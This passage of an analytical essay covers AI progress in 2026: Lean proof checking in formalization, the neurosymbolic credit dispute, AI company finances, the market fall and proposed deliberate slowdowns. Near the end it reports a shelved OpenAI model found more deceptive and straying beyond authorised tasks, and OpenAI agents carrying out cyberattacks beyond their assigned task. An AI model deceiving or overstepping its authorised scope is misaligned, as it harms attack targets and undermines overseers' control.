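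These results don't show how much Lean contributed, because every system had it. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 with tools switched on and off. The model had to translate the statements of 400 theorems from graduate-level textbooks into Lean, without proofs. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models agreed that it meant the same as the original. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

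| Tools available | Compiled | Compiled and faithful | Faithful share of those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.25% | 19.75% | 75% |
| Library search | 45.5% | 33.0% | 73% |
| Lean's compiler feedback | 91.5% | 61.25% | 67% |
| Both | 87.25% | 62.0% | 71% |

Feedback from Lean tripled the number of faithful translations, whereas a network specially trained for translation added only 0.9 points on average. The whole gain from Lean came from getting more statements to compile, and those that compiled were no more likely to be faithful than without the feedback. The comparison also somewhat overstates the benefit of Lean, because the model without tools had one attempt and the others had up to 24 steps.

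### The dispute over credit

Marcus regards these systems as a vindication. His *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* counted AlphaProof, AlphaEvolve and any model that runs code as neurosymbolic. His main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code had leaked. At its centre he found a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, made up largely of if-then rules, and he concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling". In a November interview reported in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he said that all the companies now surround their models with conventional programs but don't want to admit it.

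Infobae also cites a university study that classed 98.4% of Claude Code's code as infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. The percentage doesn't show whether the model or the surrounding program deserves the credit, because the leaked code didn't include the model. A count of program lines also leaves out what the model has learned, which is stored in its weights.

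Part of the dispute is about what "neuro-symbolic" means. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, describe the field as a "broad church", and Marra and colleagues also cite AlphaProof and Lean-based agents as combinations of neural and symbolic methods. By that definition Marcus is right. But the definition also covers a chatbot with a calculator, so it doesn't help a developer decide whether to spend more on the network or the rules.

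The usual reply is that the network does the inventing and uses Lean as a mathematician uses a calculator. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 Claude found a new result about the zeta function and offered to write it up as a paper. The Lean version came afterwards, while two of the company's mathematicians examined the argument. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gave Claude Code only a definition and the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, and asked it to prove the theorem without the mathlib library. He says the AI invented the mathematics it needed and Lean verified each step.

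Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from September, fits Marcus's view better. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. The argument followed a published 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's proof, so the main ideas were human. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the same agents with the same weights had failed before they received a software platform for coordinating their work. Ordinary software made the difference, but it organised the agents and did not reason for them.

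Experiments that change one part at a time can separate the two explanations. When Tsoukalas and colleagues kept Lean but used weaker networks, the successes disappeared. As networks improved, a simple loop could match a carefully engineered one. Both findings support the reply to Marcus. When Zhang and colleagues kept the network but removed Lean's feedback, most of the successes disappeared. However, their test required valid Lean code, so removing the compiler's feedback was bound to hurt the results.

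A fairer experiment would give one model the same compute on the same open problems, once with Lean and once with only its own judgement, and have mathematicians grade the proofs. If the model found about as many correct proofs without Lean, Lean would mainly be a filter that saves mathematicians' time. If it found far fewer, Lean would be helping it discover them. The experiment would still miss Lean's role in training. Marra and colleagues point out that developers use proof checkers and solvers to provide training signals, so a network that finds proofs well on its own may have learned to do so from a symbolic program's feedback. Testing that would require a second network trained without those signals.

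On current evidence, most of the recent growth in what these systems can prove comes from better networks, and the proofs can be trusted because the checker verifies them. Marcus's claim that symbolic parts matter more than scale has better support in some narrow tasks. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a robotics comparison in which a hybrid used almost 100 times less energy than a purely neural system. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was purpose-built and that a general system would have to work out which rules a task needs.

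### Tasks without a checker

After the Riemann proof, Marcus quoted the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that it doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. Much of a tax return follows written rules, so a program could in principle check that part once someone had translated the rules into code, but no set of rules determines whether a negotiator got a good deal.

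Software is the closest field to mathematics, because programs are exact and Lean can prove that they meet a specification. The model that nearly completed PutnamBench also settled 597 of 600 conditions taken from program-verification work, and all 189 tasks in another test. But specifications are scarce because writing them takes expertise in both programming and proof, so existing test sets contain only hundreds of tasks. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* generates new tasks automatically from programming-contest problems. These problems define exactly what a program should do, unlike most customer requests, such as one for a "simple" booking page.

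Amazon sells a service that extends checking to ordinary documents. Brooker explains that a language model extracts rules from a company's documents and facts from a chatbot's answer, and a logic solver tests whether the facts are consistent with the rules. If a shop accepts returns within 30 days and its chatbot tells a customer that day 35 is fine, the solver would flag the contradiction. The solver's logic is exact, but the language model can get the rules wrong. If it overlooked a clause that gives faulty goods 60 days, the solver would reject a correct answer that a faulty item can be returned on day 35.

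A shield blocks any action by an agent that would break a formal rule. Marra and colleagues distinguish this from training with penalties, which encourages an agent to obey a rule but doesn't force it to. A shield might stop a delivery robot from entering a road while a car is approaching. The guarantee holds only if the robot's cameras detect the car, and checking many steps ahead can require far more computation.

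Where no formal rule exists, developers often use a second language model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues had to do this even in mathematics, because Lean can't check whether a formal statement has the same meaning as the textbook version. A Lean expert reviewed 138 translations that the judges had accepted and rejected three, an error rate of about 2%. The expert could see the judges' scores, which may have influenced the result, and didn't review translations that the judges had rejected. Business plans and research proposals are even harder to judge, because experts may disagree about their quality, leaving no agreed answer for measuring the judge's mistakes.

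## Slowdowns caused by money or by deliberate limits

AI progress could slow even if larger models, reinforcement learning and proof checkers kept working as well as they do now. Developers could run short of money for chips, or hold back on purpose until they trust their models more. Both became real possibilities in autumn 2026, when technology shares fell sharply and the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace.

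### Why developers depend on investors

A developer has to order computing power long before customers pay for it. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Suppose a company has $10 billion in revenue this year, expects $30 billion next year, and spends half its revenue on compute. It must commit $15 billion now for next year's compute, which is more than this year's revenue, so it needs investors or lenders even if every sale is profitable.

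The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, do much of the building. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* puts capital spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at roughly $700 billion in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027. Microsoft and Amazon, the only two that disclose AI revenue, together earn $60–70 billion a year from it and are spending around $400 billion. Equipment lasts for more than a year, but even spread over four years, that spending comes to $100 billion a year, before the cost of electricity and staff. The hyperscalers increasingly borrow the difference. They issued about $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026.

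The two leading AI developers are in very different financial positions. The revenues and losses below come from Jin's Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, and the last two rows are calculated from them.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
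| Loss per dollar of revenue | 3 cents | $1.09 |
| Cut in costs needed to break even | 3% | 52% |

OpenAI's loss is an adjusted figure, so the companies may not count the same costs, but accounting differences can't explain a gap this large. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that came from the rising value of notes that investors can swap for shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss.

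Anthropic's risk comes from the compute it has promised to buy. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $68 billion when annualized.

### The market fall, and two explanations of it

Chip shares fell 27% between early October and mid-November, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. Investors' worries included rising debt, a possible slowdown in data-centre construction after the US midterm elections, and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

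Between 6 and 12 November, Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers who look after $461 billion. Those who said companies were overinvesting outnumbered those who said they were underinvesting by a record 38 percentage points. CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* adds that 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 3% expected a recession. The managers were worried about AI spending in particular, and many had already responded by selling technology shares.

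Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, thinks a financial reckoning is overdue. He argues that all the developers use similar methods and data, so none can keep a lead for long. Competition drives prices down, while training and running the models remain expensive. He adds that customers get poor returns because the models are unreliable. He accepts that the models may be improving but doubts they will improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment.

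Anthropic's filing contradicts one part of this. After paying to serve its customers, the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with 12 cents a year earlier. Running the models is therefore no longer the obstacle to profit at Anthropic, whose remaining losses come mainly from research. Marcus's point about competition is better supported, since OpenAI has cut its prices to win customers.

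His timing has been less reliable, as he concedes, because high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. On 13 November he wrote that Anthropic's stock-market listing could be in jeopardy, and that the company would be lucky to be worth $1.5 trillion. Three days later, in *Game over, man*, he wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped. Anthropic listed on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The share price was above the range it had first proposed, and the company and its existing shareholders raised over $107 billion, including a private placement (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The shares closed 17% higher on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). About a quarter of the money came from seven companies that supply the AI industry with chips or computing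 power, including Nvidia and Google, so the sum raised is weaker evidence of outside confidence than its size suggests.

David Cahn, an early-stage investor, agrees with Marcus that capital spending had become unsustainable. But his *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026) argues that shares fell while the technology was improving faster than ever. His examples from the previous six months include chip design, circuit boards and battery research, and he has seen start-ups improve their products simply by switching to the newest model. Cahn invests in such companies, which gives him a reason to be enthusiastic, but the loss curves and research results of 2026 also suggest that the technology was improving. A fall in share prices shows that investors expect lower or later profits, and they can expect this for many reasons besides a technical stall.

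### The 1984 chain, link by link

In popular histories, an AI winter begins with pessimism among researchers, which spreads to the press, then leads funders to make cuts, and ends serious research.

Researchers close to the leading companies worry more about rapid progress than about a slowdown. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes an October conference of AI researchers, executives and activists where the main fear was that AI was improving too fast to control. One lab employee compared the moment to December 2019, just before the Covid pandemic. The conference attracts people who worry about AI's risks, so it doesn't represent the whole field. At an industry summit covered by Newcomer, a newsletter about venture capital, 80% of those polled thought AI was in a bubble, but few doubted the scale of the opportunity.

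Press coverage has become more pessimistic, but mostly about returns on investment. The pessimism came from share prices and borrowing costs, so events aren't following the order in the popular account of AI winters.

Funders have become more selective but have not made severe cuts. The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026) reports that the Australian data-centre company Firmus pulled back from a planned listing, and OpenAI has postponed its own until 2027. Yet Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in its largest share sale, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, and the hyperscalers plan to spend more in 2027 than in 2026. A spending cut by a hyperscaler would be the clearest sign that limited funding had begun to slow scaling.

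Serious research continues. Anthropic released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its shares began trading.

On a 1984 panel, Roger Schank worried that disappointed companies would complain to the officials who controlled research money. Some customers are disappointed now. The Business Times cites a July 2025 MIT study in which 95% of organisations saw no measurable return after six months. But according to Hindustan Times, the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year has grown from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 in twelve months. John McDermott guessed on the same panel that customers would learn what the systems could do and keep paying, and so far his guess has been closer.

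No single organisation can now cut off funding as the Pentagon could in the 1980s, but Nvidia comes closest. It has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, guaranteed up to $105 billion of leases on a data-centre campus that will house OpenAI's chips, and agreed to buy capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave can't sell. When Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, Marcus expected the interim chief to stop financing the industry. Mowshowitz writes that by late November the market had fallen so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate Huang. His reinstatement removed one immediate threat to funding but also showed how much the industry depended on one supplier.

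In early December 2026, then, money for AI is more expensive than it was in the summer, but neither funding nor interest has collapsed.

### Railways, fibre and chips

A crash in share prices can ruin investors but leave the technology in use. Britain's railway mania collapsed in 1847 and wiped out thousands of investors, but the country kept its railways. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies put roughly $500 billion into networks. By 2001 customers were using only a small, single-digit percentage of the fibre laid in America, and WorldCom and Global Crossing later collapsed. The fibre now carries internet traffic. The investor Ruchir Sharma, quoted in The Week, expects the same of AI, with damage that would be "severe but not permanent".

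Chips become obsolete much faster than track or cable. The Business Times estimates that a graphics processor is economically useful for only two to five years. If demand arrives two years late, a fibre cable that lasts 25 years loses 8% of its useful life, while a chip that lasts four years loses half. Investors who bought bankrupt fibre networks cheaply could wait for customers. Buyers of bankrupt data centres would get buildings and power connections that keep their value, but they would soon need to replace the chips.

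The present boom also has an advantage over fibre, most of which lay unused, because Anthropic says in its filing that customers want more computing power than it can supply. When chips do sit idle, it is often for lack of electricity or buildings. Local opposition blocked or delayed about $200 billion of data-centre projects in the first half of 2026, according to the monitoring group Data Center Watch.

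The strength of demand is still uncertain because AI companies and their suppliers buy so much from one another. Banks, retailers, hospitals and manufacturers ultimately have to pay for this spending. Bloomberg's *Oaktree’s Howard Marks Says AI Stumbles Boosted Skepticism* quotes Jody Jonsson of the investment company Capital Group, who warns that companies keep much of the debt off their balance sheets. She says the system becomes more fragile the more they lend their credit to one another.

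### How a cut in spending would slow progress

A cut in compute spending would probably fall hardest on research, since a company that stops serving customers loses its income. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic cut the total by a quarter without reducing what it spends on serving customers, those three uses would lose about 38% of their budget, or about 75% if it cut the total by half.

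To turn this into a rough estimate of progress, suppose that a company normally triples its research compute each year and that better methods make each unit three times as productive, so its effective compute grows ninefold. Suppose also that each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as a year earlier. The table compares how many times effective compute would double in one year with how many times it doubles in a normal year.

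| Spending on compute | Research compute after a year | Pace if methods improve as before | Pace if methods improve half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises as usual | 3× | 100% | |
| Stays flat | 1.4× | 65% | 40% |
| Falls by a quarter | 0.87× | 44% | 19% |
| Falls by half | 0.34× | 1% | Below zero |

The last column matters because researchers need compute to test new methods, so a company with less compute would find fewer of them. A pace below zero means a new training run would be worth less than the previous one. Existing models would remain available, so abilities would stop improving rather than decline.

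The threefold rates are assumptions, and a company could protect its largest training run by cancelling other experiments. The rows with cuts cover only one year, and if spending then held steady, the pace would recover to that of the second row. Still, the calculation suggests that flat spending would slow progress considerably without ending it, and that a deep cut could nearly stall it even if no method had reached its limit.

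If investors stopped providing money tomorrow, some companies would have to cut more than others. Anthropic could almost pay for its current research from revenue, though not for everything it has on order. OpenAI would have to halve its costs. If that included halving its compute spending, and OpenAI divided its compute as Anthropic does, it would be in the bottom row of the table.

Start-ups would suffer most. Cahn points out that software companies survived the 2022 downturn by cutting staff, whereas AI start-ups have few staff and spend almost everything on processors. Many venture funds have also used up their 2026 budgets. Critics who hope that a crash would make room for a new paradigm should worry, because LeCun's world-model company could not promise early revenue, and most rivals to the transformer also depend on patient investors. Cheap processors from failed companies might help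 university researchers for a few years, but a shortage of money could easily leave the field more dependent on scaled-up language models.

### Limits that developers choose

In late September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

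Dario Amodei had called for a wider slowdown that same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and adds that "progress will still seem fast". His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

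The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's plan. Each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not propose to halt training.

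The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei, but Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Their refusal is a serious obstacle because, as Amodei acknowledges, some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

In November, OpenAI proposed a way to measure such a limit when it published its log-perplexity figures. Jakub Pachocki wants companies to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve in safety monitoring before they pass it. Hindustan Times reports that current tools for auditing models start to work less well at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased model had already reached 0.732. At the rate METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would get from there to a limit of 0.70 in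 about two and a half months, or to one of 0.68 in four.

Perplexity is hard to compare across companies, and a limit on it would cover only pretraining. A company that had reached the limit could still improve its models through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, as OpenAI did between 2023 and 2025, so an agreement to slow progress overall would need other measures too.

Financial commitments make any pause harder to keep. On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But once its suppliers deliver, Anthropic's five largest deals will cost it an average of $8.6 billion a month, whether or not it has a new model to sell.

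### How a pause can look like a stall

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's remark that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Because outsiders mostly see the models that companies release, progress would then appear to stop even though it continued privately.

Suppose a company's best model gains 16 points a year on a capability index, and the company releases each model two months after training it. If new safety checks lengthen the delay to eight months, public scores stay flat for six months, which looks like a plateau to outsiders, and then rise at the old rate. If the checks keep lengthening the delay by half a month every month, public scores rise by only 8 points a year, even though the company's best model still gains 16.

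A common limit on perplexity would be even easier to mistake for a technical limit on scaling. Several companies' loss curves would flatten at about the same level, as they would if the data or the transformer imposed a shared floor.

Evidence from inside the companies can distinguish a technical stall from a slowdown caused by money or deliberate limits. In a technical stall, unreleased models are no better than public ones, even though developers have used more compute on them. In late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models with clearly lower loss than anything they sold. If the leading developers agreed to slow down, and Chinese companies outside the agreement kept improving and overtook them, the limit can't have been technical. If the Chinese companies didn't overtake them, that would show little, since developers who learn from the leaders' models may slow down when the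 leaders do. A slowdown caused by money should show up in cancelled chip orders well before it shows up in test scores.

A company that had run out of ideas could also call its stall a safety pause. Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's essay as marketing ahead of the share sale. In September, outsiders had little evidence beyond OpenAI's word that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed on safety rather than ability. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A technical wall is therefore an unlikely reason for the delay. Outsiders would find it much harder to judge the cause of a delay of a year or more. Evaluators with employee-like access could see whether a better model existed, but they may not be free to publish the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show.
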